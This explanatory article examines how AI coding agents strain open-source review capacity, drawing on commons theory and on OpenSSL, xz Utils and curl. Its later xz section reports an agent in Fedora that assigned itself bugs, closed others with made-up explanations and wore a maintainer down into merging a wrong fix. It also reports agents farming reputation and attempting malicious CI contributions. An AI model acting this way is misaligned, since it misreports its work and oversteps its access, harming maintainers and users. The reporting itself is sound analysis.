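# Who maintains shared software when AI agents write most of the code

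## Shared code, the people who look after it, and the theory of the commons

Open-source software is software whose authors publish its code and let anyone use, change and share it, usually free of charge. Much of it consists of libraries, which are ready-made code that other programs use for a particular job, such as encrypting a connection or transferring a file. Some libraries are shared software infrastructure, meaning freely available code that very many other programs depend on. The maintainers of a project have the authority to accept changes to it and are responsible for its releases. Quite often, one person does this work in their spare time.

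Coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, test and submit code with little step-by-step direction, have made changes, bug reports and even whole rewrites easy to produce. Someone must still judge each one and take responsibility for it. Whether agents strengthen or weaken shared software therefore depends on stewardship (long-term responsibility for a shared resource on behalf of those who depend on it), review capacity (the time and expertise available to judge contributions and reports), and accountability (whether an identifiable person answers for a change once it is in use).

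### How software comes to rest on other people's code

A programmer who builds an online shop seldom writes code for reading dates or compressing images. The programmer lists suitable libraries in a short file, and a tool called a package manager downloads and installs them from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript. The package manager also installs the libraries that those libraries depend on, and the ones that those depend on in turn. A shop that lists twenty libraries can easily end up with several hundred, most of which nobody at the shop has heard of. When a maintainer releases a new version of one of them, the next update can bring its repairs and mistakes into every program that depends on it.

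Suppose the shop's programmer discovers that the date library mishandles 29 February. The programmer copies the library's code, corrects the copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews and then merges or refuses. On GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code, the request shows the old and new lines and the sender's explanation. Automated tests usually run first. A maintainer then reads the change and considers questions the tests cannot settle, such as whether it fixes the cause or hides the symptom, whether it will break programs that rely on the old behaviour, and whether the project wants it at all. The maintainer may ask for revisions and read the result again, sometimes over weeks.

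The programmer in this example is an outside contributor, someone who sends changes but, unlike a core contributor, has no standing authority in the project. The difference matters most after the merge, when the outside contributor returns to other work and the maintainer becomes responsible for the new code. If an operating system update breaks that code three years later, the maintainer has to repair it, so even a good change adds a little to the maintainer's work for as long as the project keeps it.

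An open-source licence does not oblige maintainers to support their software, repair it or read pull requests. It is a permission from the copyright holder. The MIT License, a common one, lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the software provided that the copyright notice stays with it, and it disclaims all warranty. The GNU General Public License adds the condition that anyone who distributes a modified version must offer its code on the same terms. If a maintainer ignores someone's change, that person's only remedy, though a considerable one, is to publish the altered copy as a separate project, called a fork.

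### Who does the work

The newest broad figures on maintainers predate the spread of coding agents. In mid-2024 Tidelift, a company that sold subscriptions to businesses and paid maintainers out of the proceeds, surveyed more than 400 maintainers. Grams reported in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 60% called themselves unpaid hobbyists, the same share as the year before. Of all respondents, 44% were unpaid and would have appreciated pay, 16% were unpaid and did not want it, 24% earned some of their income from maintenance, and 12% earned most or all of it that way. IT Brew still relied on this survey in April 2026, in *The challenge of continuity in open-source development*. The article also cited a new survey of 712 people who worked with open source in their organisations, 98% of whom had kept up or increased their use over the past year.

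*Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless*, by Grams, reports that 60% of maintainers in Tidelift's survey had quit or considered quitting a project, compared with 58% in 2023 and 59% in 2021. The 60% is not a departure rate, though people often quote it as one. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* breaks the 2023 figure into 22% who had quit and 36% who had only considered it. The question covered any one of a person's projects, so someone who dropped a minor package and kept two others counts as having quit. The most common reasons were competing demands of life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%).

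It is hard to say how well 400 volunteers represent all maintainers, especially since the company that surveyed them made its money from the problem. The answers have at least been steady over three rounds. Better data will be difficult to collect because CHAOSS, a Linux Foundation project that defines measures of open-source health, specifies its burnout measure through surveys and interviews alone. *BurnRiSc* (2026) points out that every study therefore has to recruit its own participants.

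Package registries provide evidence on the number of people per project that does not depend on who replies to a survey. Open Source Security (2025) counted the maintainers of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads in a month and found that about half had only one. The proportion was similar at other download thresholds except the highest, where nine of the ten packages with over a billion downloads had several maintainers. Many people own more than one package, so there are fewer individuals than packages. The count is imperfect because a registry lists the accounts allowed to publish a release. A package that lists three accounts may have only one active maintainer, and a single account may be shared within a company.

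In Tidelift's survey, 61% of unpaid maintainers worked alone, against 26% of paid ones, though Grams declined to say which caused the other. Having only one maintainer limits what anyone can ask of a project. The experts who drew up SLSA, a set of standards for protecting software on its way from author to user, wanted two people to review every change, but they had to drop the requirement from version 1.0 because so many projects have only one maintainer.

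Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public* (2020), written before AI agents could write pull requests, gives the history behind these numbers. The public image of open source came from projects such as Linux, which had many contributors who argued, specialised and replaced one another. Eghbal found that many popular projects of the GitHub era look more like a stadium, in which one or a few maintainers perform before a crowd of users who hardly know each other. GitHub had made it easy for a stranger to send a single change and never return. Eghbal called a contribution "extractive" when the work of reviewing and merging it outweighs its benefit to the maintainers, whose attention she saw as scarce.

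### How much of the code agents write

The largest count appears in *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual account of activity on its platform, published on 28 October 2026. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Mercer, 2026, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*). That made 110 million agent-drafted pull requests in one month, about six times the number in March. GitHub dated the acceleration to around June and mentioned better models, better tools and more use of cloud agents, without crediting any one of them.

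The 40% figure is for GitHub as a whole. The report's activity totals generally include private repositories (a repository is a project's store of code), so the figure most likely covers a great deal of company code that outsiders never see. Estimates for public code are lower. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, a daily tracker, found agent markings on 32.5% of the public pull requests it had sampled up to 27 September 2026. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) examined a million repositories of critical open-source software and found agents as co-authors on 2% of pull requests in October 2025 and 10% in May 2026. GitHub's platform-wide share had already reached 17% in March 2026. The methods differ, but agent use seems to be rising in critical shared code too, some way behind the rest of GitHub.

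A share of pull requests is also not the same as a share of code. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that GitHub counts first drafts from agents it can detect, whatever the number of lines, and regards the result as a floor. Agents often leave traces, such as a configuration file or a co-author's name on a change, but code that a programmer accepts from an AI assistant inside an editor leaves none. The amount of undetected agent work may be large. If 110 million was a little over 40% of September's pull requests, the total was somewhat under 275 million. If agents opened a sixth of that 110 million in March, and this was 17% of all pull requests, March's total was about 108 million. Pull requests with no detected agent would then have risen from roughly 90 million to something like 150 million in half a year. Programmers may have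 become that much busier, but a good part of the increase could be undetected agent work.

Measurements on GitHub do not yet quite show agents writing most of the code. If the trend between the March and September figures continued in a straight line, agents would account for half of all pull requests in about December 2026, though undetected use may mean they reached half sooner. For a reviewer, the exact share matters less than the volume. Merged pull requests rose to 1.3 billion in the year to September 2026, from 402 million two years earlier, and the number of experienced reviewers is unlikely to have tripled too. Agent-started requests also touch several files more often than others do (87% against 79%).

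### Too little upkeep and too much demand

Code does not wear out with use, so a million programs can run the same date library without making it any worse. Economists call such a good non-rival. An open licence also makes the library non-excludable, because it shuts nobody out. Goods with both properties are public goods, and too few people usually pay for them. A shop that uses the library gains from a repair whether or not it contributed, and so do its competitors, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to act. This is free riding, and it leads to underprovision, which here means too little maintenance. Having more users does not solve the problem. Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages, has gained users while its income fell.

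Review capacity, by contrast, is used up, because an hour that a maintainer spends on one pull request is not available for any other. Here the danger is overuse, and the classic account of overuse is "The Tragedy of the Commons", an essay that the ecologist Garrett Hardin published in *Science* in 1968. A commons is a resource shared by many people that can be overused or neglected unless they govern it. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. If an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner and does damage worth *c* to the grass, shared equally among *n* herders, the owner gains 1 − *c*/*n*, while the herders together gain 1 − *c*. Whenever *c* lies between 1 and *n*, the extra animal benefits its owner and harms the group. Every herder therefore adds animals, and the pasture is ruined although nobody wanted that. Hardin saw two solutions, private ownership or coercion by common consent.

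*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) applies the argument to code. It concerns AI slop, meaning AI output that looks competent, is easy to produce in bulk and takes others effort to check. A contributor weighs the benefit of a pull request (a repaired bug, a fuller public record, perhaps a reward) against their own effort, not the reviewer's. An outside contributor is therefore less restrained than Hardin's herder, who bears one *n*th of the damage. The work itself used to restrain contributors, since few people would spend two evenings on a change they did not care about. Agents remove most of that work but do not reduce the reviewer's. The paper opens with the case of curl, a file-transfer tool and library whose maintainers received a flood of unfounded AI-written security reports and later a flood of accurate ones.

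The analogy is imperfect because every extra cow eats grass, whereas a careful pull request can add more to a project than it takes. Baltes and colleagues make this point about contributions that their senders have verified. Whether the commons is being overgrazed therefore depends on the mix of careful and careless pull requests, and their evidence on that mix is weak. It comes from an earlier study, *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), in which the same three researchers coded 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News. One team in these posts had 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. At an hour per pull request, reviewing them would fill most of each reviewer's working day. But the researchers found the discussions by searching for the phrase "ai slop", and they dropped one thread because it dwelt on successful uses of AI. The study is good evidence of how the burden works and what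 annoys the people who carry it, but not of how common it is.

AI may also add to review capacity. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) describes maintainers already using it to sort incoming issues, spot duplicates and apply labels, which leaves them more time for decisions that need a person. Baltes and colleagues answer that as long as a human has to check any part of a contribution, total review time grows with the number of contributions. That is right, but the total also depends on how many human minutes each contribution needs. If contributions rise sixfold and AI cuts the minutes to a sixth, total review time stays the same. Whether the minutes fall that far has to be measured, and the answer probably differs between a spelling correction and a change to encryption code.

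The two failures make each other worse. A library that nobody funds has one maintainer, who soon has more work than they can do. *BurnRiSc* describes unlimited demand from users who lose nothing by asking, with no manager who could give the work to someone else.

### Ostrom's principles and an AI-assisted bug fix

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, replied to Hardin with cases. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) Ostrom described communities that had kept pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation works in good order, some for centuries, under rules of their own making. In the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, the fishers drew lots each September for named fishing spots and then moved along by one spot a day, so that everybody had a turn at the best water. Each fisher knew whose turn it was and had every reason to complain of a cheat. From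 many such cases, and from failures, Ostrom drew eight features that the lasting institutions tended to share:

1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. Fit with local conditions: rules on taking and on upkeep suit the place and each other.
3. Collective choice: most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. Monitoring: those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
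5. Graduated sanctions: a first offence brings a mild penalty, and repeated offences bring heavier ones.
6. Conflict resolution: users have quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Recognition of the right to organise: outside authorities do not overturn the users' rules.
8. Nested enterprises: in larger systems, small units manage local matters within bigger ones.

Baltes and colleagues turn each of these into rules for software, and follow one contributor who has fixed a bug with AI help. Before asking for a review, the contributor reads through the changed lines, explains what the code should now do, and supplies a regression test, which catches the bug if it returns. The contributor also fills in a form stating which AI tools they used, which parts they checked personally, and how. This evidence forms the project's boundary. Nobody can verify that people disclose their use of AI, so the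 same requirements apply to every change, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The amount of evidence required depends on local conditions. A correction to the documentation may need only a sentence, while a change to login code needs tests and a detailed explanation. When reviewers are short of time, every code change needs both.

Contributors and reviewers agree on these requirements together and write them down, starting from norms that programmers already hold, such as "It's not AI's code, it's my code." In the example, this norm makes the contributor answerable for code that an AI wrote. To help reviewers monitor compliance, the repository's tools show the evidence beside the change and run the regression test on the old code, where it should fail if it actually tests the repair. A contributor who leaves something out gets the request back with a note of what is missing. One who repeatedly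 breaks the rules, for instance by lying about AI use, loses the right to keep many requests open or to merge. A reviewer who cannot follow part of the repair may ask the contributor to explain it line by line, and a contributor who thinks this unfair may appeal to a designated maintainer.

The last two principles involve organizations outside the project. Baltes and colleagues want sites like GitHub to let each project decide who may send it changes and how many, which GitHub started to allow in 2026. They also think companies should require their programmers to follow the rules of the projects they use. Software foundations could collect figures on review effort from many projects and present them to the firms that build coding agents.

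These are proposals, and Baltes and colleagues ask the projects that adopt them to measure review effort and defects before and after. One difficulty is that an agent can fill in the form, write the explanation and produce the test, so a requirement that takes a person half an hour may take an agent's owner no time. The test that must fail on the old code is harder to fake than the explanation. A walkthrough is harder still, but it takes up the reviewer's time, so the proposal reserves it mainly for newcomers, people with a poor record and specific doubts.

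### Where a software project differs from a fishery

Ostrom's theory concerns people who cannot easily do without a shared resource or get away from one another. The cases in *Governing the Commons* involve groups of about 50 to 15,000 people who depend heavily on the resource for their living. A fisher in Alanya who cheats will see the others at the harbour the next morning. Someone who submits an agent's pull request may never have used the library, need never come back, and can open a new account for free. Graduated sanctions are much less effective there because they depend on the offender wanting to stay.

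Shared code is also governed differently from the commons Ostrom studied. Many projects have a single maintainer who sets the rules. About half of the most downloaded npm packages have only one, so there is often nobody else to take part in a collective decision. Maintainers sometimes abuse this power, but the right to fork limits it. Programmers who dislike the rules can copy the whole project, announce better rules and invite everyone to follow, which fishers cannot do with the sea. The threat of a fork partly serves the purpose that voting served in Ostrom's communities.

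A fork, however, copies the code but not the people who maintain it. Forking helps more with a bad leader than with a shortage of reviewers, since it splits the reviewers between two projects that do the same work. *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations* (2020) treats forking as one response to a maintainer who disappears, and finds a more collective response in several package ecosystems, where organisations of volunteers maintain packages together over the long term. This is closer to the collective management Ostrom studied than anything a lone maintainer can arrange, and it helps with upkeep, which is limited by the number of people willing to do it.

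Maintainers have a remedy for overuse that Ostrom's fishers lacked. Review capacity is the maintainers' own time, and they can stop offering it to strangers. The licence gives the public the code but does not oblige maintainers to review contributions. Restricting who may submit code, by invitation, approval or closure, is called gating, and it can end an overload in an afternoon. But gating threatens succession, the process by which newcomers become contributors and then maintainers, because most newcomers start by sending small changes. A project that gates submissions to protect its reviewers now may have nobody to replace them in five years.

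Before agents arrived, projects had very different ways of deciding whom to trust, and Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects* compares two of them. Early npm developers shared publishing rights freely, and a popular 2013 blog post advised giving commit access, the power to change the code directly, to anybody who sent a pull request. Dominic Tarr followed that custom and handed a package to a helpful stranger who turned out to be malicious. Debian, a long-lived free operating system, asks candidates to work through a manual, find a mentor and meet in person a maintainer who can vouch for their identity. Developers who followed the npm custom treated a submitted change as a sign of commitment, which was risky even when the change had taken someone an evening to write. Debian tests for commitment separately from the code, so its procedure is no easier to pass when agents make code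 quick to produce.

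## OpenSSL and xz Utils: critical libraries run by a handful of people

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts traffic for a large part of the internet's servers. xz Utils is a compression library and set of tools that comes with almost every Linux system. Each had very few maintainers when a serious security flaw was discovered, in 2014 for OpenSSL and 2024 for xz. The OpenSSL flaw was an honest mistake, but the xz flaw was planted deliberately, so funding, which helped OpenSSL a great deal, would solve only part of the problem for xz.

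### Heartbleed and the money that followed it

In 2012 OpenSSL added the heartbeat, a feature that lets one computer check that the other end of a quiet connection is still there. The sender sends a short text and states its length, and the receiver returns the same text. OpenSSL's code did not check the stated length against the real one. Someone who sent one letter and claimed to have sent 64,000 got back the letter and whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's secret key. Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student in Germany, had written the feature, and Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's core contributors, had reviewed it and had not noticed that the check was missing. Two years later, researchers at Google and at the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found the flaw. When it became public on 7 April 2014, under the name Heartbleed,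 about 17% of the web's secure servers had the faulty feature switched on.

That week Steve Marquess, who managed the OpenSSL Software Foundation's finances, described them publicly. The project usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Contract work brought in more, though never over $1 million in a year, and only Henson worked on OpenSSL full time. Marquess thought the library needed at least six full-time people.

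Companies with billions in revenue had relied on this arrangement for years, as the theory of free riding predicts, and acted only after a disaster. On 24 April 2014 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, and one of the fund's first grants paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. A joint fund eases free riding because each firm knows its competitors are paying too. heise online's *Open-source developers are working themselves sick on AI bugs* describes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, as almost envious of projects whose disasters brought them attention and money.

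Reviewing changed as much as funding did. OpenSSL publishes yearly counts of contributors, commits (recorded changes to the code) and reviews:

| Year | Contributors | Commits | Recorded reviews | Reviews per commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 7 | 1,279 | 2 | under 0.01 |
| 2014 | 127 | 2,478 | 1,237 | 0.5 |
| 2016 | 143 | 4,857 | 5,976 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 126 | 3,403 | 7,890 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | 166 | 4,558 | 11,395 | 2.5 |
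| 2026, to early November | 219 | 5,897 | 14,782 | 2.5 |

These figures come from OpenSSL's public code history and commit messages, so the early rows leave out any reviewing that nobody recorded. Even so, the change after Heartbleed is large. The last two rows are the most relevant to the effect of AI. With almost two months of 2026 left, commits had already passed the 2025 total by 29%, and reviews had kept pace.

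The project paid for that extra reviewing. Two bodies now run OpenSSL, a non-profit Foundation and a Corporation that sells support. The OpenSSL Foundation (2024), presenting its first annual report, said that gifts from sponsors including Bloomberg, Microsoft and NetApp had helped it expand its paid staff. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026) reported that it had 21 staff at the end of 2025, nearly double its earlier capacity, and did not rely on donations or sponsorships. The code is still free to everyone, but the Corporation can withhold support from those who do not pay, which avoids the free-rider problem. OpenSSL's statistics for 2025 and for 2026 show that the Corporation's people did 3,721 reviews in 2025 and 7,216 in the first ten months of 2026, an increase of about 3,500, which is slightly larger than the increase for the whole project.

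The work is also less concentrated than it was, though a handful of people still do most of it. Tomáš Mráz, chief technical officer of the Foundation, gave 25% of all reviews in 2025 and 18% in 2026, and the share given by the five busiest reviewers fell from 67% to 54%. Volunteers with no company behind them wrote a quarter of the commits in 2026 but gave only 3% of the reviews, so paid developers do almost all of the reviewing.

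OpenSSL's governance has opened up somewhat. In February 2026 the OpenSSL Corporation announced the results of elections to its business and technical advisory committees. The committees have two-year seats for academics, core contributors and large businesses. This is a form of Ostrom's collective choice, although the committees only advise.

The number of sign-offs doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code. Conference speakers quoted in a Hacker News discussion complained that OpenSSL's developers had grown used to unreliable automated tests. They said a test had caught a critical flaw in version 3.0.4, but the test failed only on machines with a certain type of processor, and the developers apparently took the failures for noise. On the day the speakers prepared their slides, five of the ten latest commits had failing checks. The source is second-hand and hostile, but the complaint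 is specific, and reviewers who have learned to ignore failing tests lose one of their best ways to catch bugs.

### Who found and fixed OpenSSL's flaws in 2026

On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL published fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, all found by the AI system of AISLE, a firm that sells automated tools for finding and repairing such flaws. Three of the vulnerabilities had been in the code since 1998–2000, so human audits had missed them for a quarter of a century. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, agreed with AISLE's description of the result as AI security research that works.

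After a flaw is found, someone still has to fix it and release the fix. Mráz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, named the people who reported and fixed each flaw in the January batch. AISLE's researchers wrote five of the twelve fixes, one of them with Neil Horman of OpenSSL, all for low-severity flaws. OpenSSL's own developers wrote the fixes for the two most serious flaws. The worst, in code that reads encrypted messages, could crash a program and might have let an attacker run code on the machine. AISLE's Stanislav Fort reported it on 14 December 2025, and Igor Ustinov's fix came out six weeks later. A fix also has to go into every supported version of the library. One minor flaw, which an attacker could hardly have exploited, required new releases in seven version lines.

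Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* counts 20 flaws over three security releases between September 2025 and April 2026, and OpenSSL accepted AISLE's fixes for ten of them. According to Fort, where OpenSSL credits a fix to an AISLE researcher, the AI system generated the patch and the maintainers took it as it was or with minor changes. The person credited therefore vouched for code that a machine wrote. OpenSSL's maintainers also use AISLE's tool to check pull requests before merging them, and during 2025 it caught at least two memory errors that would otherwise have shipped. AISLE donates this additional review capacity. Fort has a product to sell, but the credits in OpenSSL's advisories support the main claims about discovery.

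After January, OpenSSL fixed seven flaws in April and 18 in June. SecurityWeek's *OpenSSL Patches High-Severity Vulnerability Found With AI* reported that a researcher at the security firm Calif had found the most serious of the June flaws with Anthropic's Claude. The Japanese software news site 窓の杜 (2026) counted nine more fixes in August and 14 in September. The latest batch, from 1 December, fixed 16 (Linuxiac, *OpenSSL 4.1.1 Released with Fixes for 16 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Together, these five releases fixed 64 flaws. By comparison, all of 2025 produced 14 CVE numbers (the public identifiers for confirmed flaws), ten of which belonged to the January batch.

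The number of flaws found should eventually fall somewhat as AI tools clear out old mistakes, but OpenSSL is adding code faster than before, and new code brings new flaws. Five of the 16 flaws in December's release were in OpenSSL's code for QUIC, a fairly new protocol for faster connections, and one of the more serious was in a recent feature that hides which site a user is visiting.

Several finders now search the same library, so they find the same flaws. AISLE reported one of April's flaws on 6 January, and Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported it again 63 days later. OpenSSL's August advisory listed one flaw that three finders had reported within three weeks. A maintainer has to read and reproduce each report and match it with the others, and most of the time spent on reports after the first is wasted. The finders are in much the same position as Hardin's herders, because each wants credit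 for a discovery and leaves the reading to the maintainers. The one thing maintainers learn from a duplicate is that the flaw is easy enough for an attacker to have found as well.

OpenSSL's maintainers have not complained in public as loudly as curl's. AISLE published a comment on the January flaws in which the project praised the quality of the firm's engagement. When OpenSSL (2026) announced an AI policy in June 2026, it acknowledged that AI models had found many of its recent vulnerabilities and reported a rise in pull requests that appeared to be at least partly AI-written. It described a legal problem. Contributors sign an agreement that gives the project the right to use their code, and the old agreement assumed that the contributor was the author. In most countries only a human author can hold copyright, so contributors may have no rights to grant in code that an AI wrote. Under the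 new agreement, they state that they do not claim to own the AI-written portions, and the Foundation accepts the code on that basis.

OpenSSL's policy requires anyone who uses AI for more than trivial help to sign the new agreement and name the tool and the model in the commit message. The project holds AI-written code to the same standard as any other and refuses submissions that no human has reviewed. "You are responsible for everything you submit", the policy reads, "whether or not AI helped write it." This makes someone answerable for each change, at least on paper. But the rule depends on contributors being honest about their tools and identities, and one xz contributor was not who they claimed to be.

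### How a stranger became a maintainer of xz

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format between 2005 and 2008, with help from others. It came to be used to compress Linux kernels and the packages of major distributions, which are complete operating systems assembled from Linux and thousands of other projects. Collin maintained the xz tools alone and without pay.

A newcomer using the name Jia Tan sent a first small patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021 (Cox, 2024, *Timeline of the xz open source attack*). More patches followed, all useful or harmless. In the spring of 2022, complaints that patches were waiting too long began to appear on the list under two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens. According to Duo, these messages also pressed Collin to add another maintainer. Collin replied that "my ability to care has been fairly limited", chiefly because of long-term mental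 health problems, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take a bigger role (message reproduced in a conference talk by the security firm Dubex, 2024). Kaspersky researchers, writing on Securelist, treat all three names as parts of one operation.

The Intercept (2024) reported that by the start of 2023 Jia Tan was a co-maintainer who could add code without anyone else's approval. Jia Tan published a release that March and, in February 2024, 28 months after the first patch, published version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor. The malicious code was disguised as test data, and one step needed to activate it appeared only in the packaged release, not in the public code history. On some Linux systems the remote-login service loads the xz library, and there the backdoor would have let the holder of a particular secret key run commands on the machine.

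Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the database PostgreSQL, was measuring something else on a test machine when remote logins began to take about half a second longer than they should and to use too much processor time. He traced the delay to xz and published the finding on 29 March 2024, when the altered versions had reached mainly test editions of the big distributions. Maintainers are usually told first, but one of xz's two maintainers was the attacker. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* quotes Freund explaining that he did not file a bug with the project because the culprit seemed to be inside it, and that he went first to Debian's security team and then to a private list for distributions.

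Funding worked at OpenSSL because a second careful reader would probably have caught Heartbleed, but at xz the second reader was the attacker. Collin had followed the advice in any guide to running a project by noticing a willing helper and handing over work gradually before giving up. Money might have helped earlier, because the campaign depended on wearing Collin down, and a maintainer with a salary and a colleague is harder to wear down. But the project would still have had to find that colleague. Debian requires candidates to meet an existing maintainer in person, which would have been harder for Jia Tan than submitting any number of good patches, since nobody has ever established who Jia Tan was.

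### Whether agents make the xz route cheaper

Whoever ran the Jia Tan persona had to produce competent patches for more than two years, answer emails and pose as other, impatient users. Coding agents can now do all of this at little cost, which suggests that such attacks will become more common. Agents mainly help attackers make more attempts. They can't make a maintainer trust a newcomer in a week, but one operator can use them to build trust in many projects at once. If each campaign independently has a one in fifty chance of gaining a maintainer's rights, an attacker who runs one will very probably fail, while an attacker who runs fifty has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

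However, patches were only part of what persuaded Collin. He was also tired and under pressure, and he had dealt with Jia Tan privately. Maintainers may also learn to discount a record of small contributions once they know how easy one is to build. That would make projects safer but harder for honest newcomers to join, since they have the same kind of record to show.

The closest thing to a test of the claim came in February 2026, when Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB and works for the security company Socket, received an email from a sender that introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent named Kai Gritun. It cited at least six merged pull requests in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, and offered to contribute to other important projects. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reported that Socket called this "reputation farming"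 and warned that it could be used to prepare for attacks. The episode makes it plausible that an agent can collect merged contributions quickly. It is weak evidence of an attack, because the sender said it was an AI agent, which an attacker in Jia Tan's position would have had good reason to hide.

A more troubling case came to light on 27 May 2026 at Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat. Adam Williamson, who works on its quality assurance, told Fedora's developers' list that an agent was working through the bug tracker from the account of a contributor, Nathan Giovannini. It had assigned itself dozens of bugs that it had no power to fix, closed others with made-up or unhelpful explanations, and sent fixes to the projects whose code Fedora packages. One wrong fix went to Anaconda, Fedora's installer. When the maintainer objected, the agent kept replying with justifications, which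 Williamson said "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) adds that several other projects accepted pull requests from the agent, and that Fedora revoked the account's group privileges.

Giovannini (2026) replied that someone had stolen the account's credentials and that the agent's actions were not his. If that is right, the operator took over an existing reputation and did not need to build one. Williamson complained of erratic and mistaken changes but did not allege a backdoor, so the effects differed from those of xz, though the code got in in a similar way. Collin gave way to repeated messages from people who appeared to be impatient users, and the Anaconda maintainer gave way to repeated confident explanations, which an agent can keep producing for as long as anyone is willing to answer.

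Datadog, which sells monitoring software, described a case in which the malice was clearer. In late February and early March 2026, an AI agent tried to make malicious contributions to several open-source projects, including Datadog's. It targeted the automated systems that build and test incoming code, where a change can do harm before any maintainer has decided to trust its sender. Datadog's existing controls withstood the attack. An attacker who can succeed this way doesn't need to spend two years gaining a maintainer's trust, as Jia Tan did.

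There is therefore little evidence that agents have made an attack like the one on xz easier in practice. None of these cases shows an agent-run account earning a maintainer's rights through months of good work and then abusing them. This is only limited reassurance, because the xz attack took 28 months to reach its backdoored release, and an attacker who started with the agents of 2025 would probably still be sending helpful patches.

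Stealing a trusted account is quicker than earning one, and attackers have been stealing them at scale. In September 2025 a self-spreading program known as Shai-Hulud moved through the npm registry, stealing developers' publishing credentials and using them to release infected versions of their packages. On 21 October 2026 someone published a tampered version of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call AI models, and Fort's firm found the password-stealing code in it three minutes later. The xz backdoor went undetected for five weeks. The comparison slightly favors the firm's scanner, since password-stealing code is a familiar pattern and the xz backdoor was custom work, but a three-minute scan can be run on every new release of a package, which is more than any volunteer could check.

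Chiang (2026) argues in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that keeping strangers out reduces the number of poor submissions. But the malicious releases in both xz and Shai-Hulud came from accounts the projects already trusted, so Chiang wants projects to put more effort into review and managing permissions. Since June 2026, GitHub has let maintainers cap the number of pull requests an outsider may have open, and since October it has let them automatically exempt people with a set number of merged pull requests. The exemption doesn't let anyone merge code, so the risk is low, but it rewards the kind of record that Kai Gritun was advertising.

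The standard defence against stolen accounts is two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Fedora discussed making it compulsory after the xz attack. Two years later, Daniel Berrangé wrote on the developers' list that the only result he could recall was a line in the documentation saying that the most privileged packagers "should" use it. Fabio Valentini objected that the rule might not have stopped the agent, which had acted through the bug tracker and GitHub, whose accounts are separate from Fedora's own. Others recalled that some of those packagers had threatened to leave if Fedora imposed the rule. Michael Catanzaro, who uses two-factor login for almost everything except Fedora, warned that anyone who took over a packager's account could send malware more or less directly to users. When asked, in effect, why nothing had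 happened, he said that everyone was busy with their usual work and nobody had made it a priority.

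## curl: from false reports to too many true ones

curl, the file-transfer tool, also comes as a library, libcurl, which other programs use to move data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg's rough estimate is thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and printers among other things. He has led the project since the late 1990s and has worked on it full-time since 2019. No company owns curl and it belongs to no foundation, though several maintainers earn money from support contracts. OpenSSL had a paid staff to absorb its wave of AI-found flaws. curl had a security team of seven, most of whom could give it only a few hours a week.

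### The bounty and the false reports

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding security flaws. curl started one in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report vulnerabilities to projects. A low-severity flaw earned roughly $500 and a high-severity one almost $5,000. For most of the period, an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, supplied the money. After five and a half years, Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* counted 477 reports, about six a month, of which 73 (15.4%) described real vulnerabilities. By the time the bounty closed, it had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000 (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*), or about $1,200 each, which is cheap for security work.

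The decline began slowly in the second half of 2024 and became severe in 2025. In July 2025, *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reported about two submissions a week, of which about 20% were obvious AI slop and only about 5% were genuine. Most of the worthless reports were therefore not obviously AI slop. Stenberg called these "human slop" and suspected that AI had misled many of their senders too, but he couldn't show it. The usual summary, that AI-written reports ended the bounty, therefore slightly overstates the evidence.

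Three or four members of the team reviewed each report, usually for half an hour each but sometimes for up to three hours, so one report took between 1.5 and 12 hours of the team's time. When 15% of reports were true, the team had to read six or seven to find a real flaw, which took 10 to 80 hours. At 5%, it had to read twenty, which took 30 to 240 hours. Most cases were probably near the bottom of those ranges, but a volunteer with three hours a week for curl could still spend all of them on one invented bug.

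The problem got worse towards the end of the year. In his weekly email of 20 December 2025, Stenberg counted twelve HackerOne submissions in seven days, none of them confirmed, although some good reports arrived by email that week. Nine more submissions came the week after, and one of those was real.

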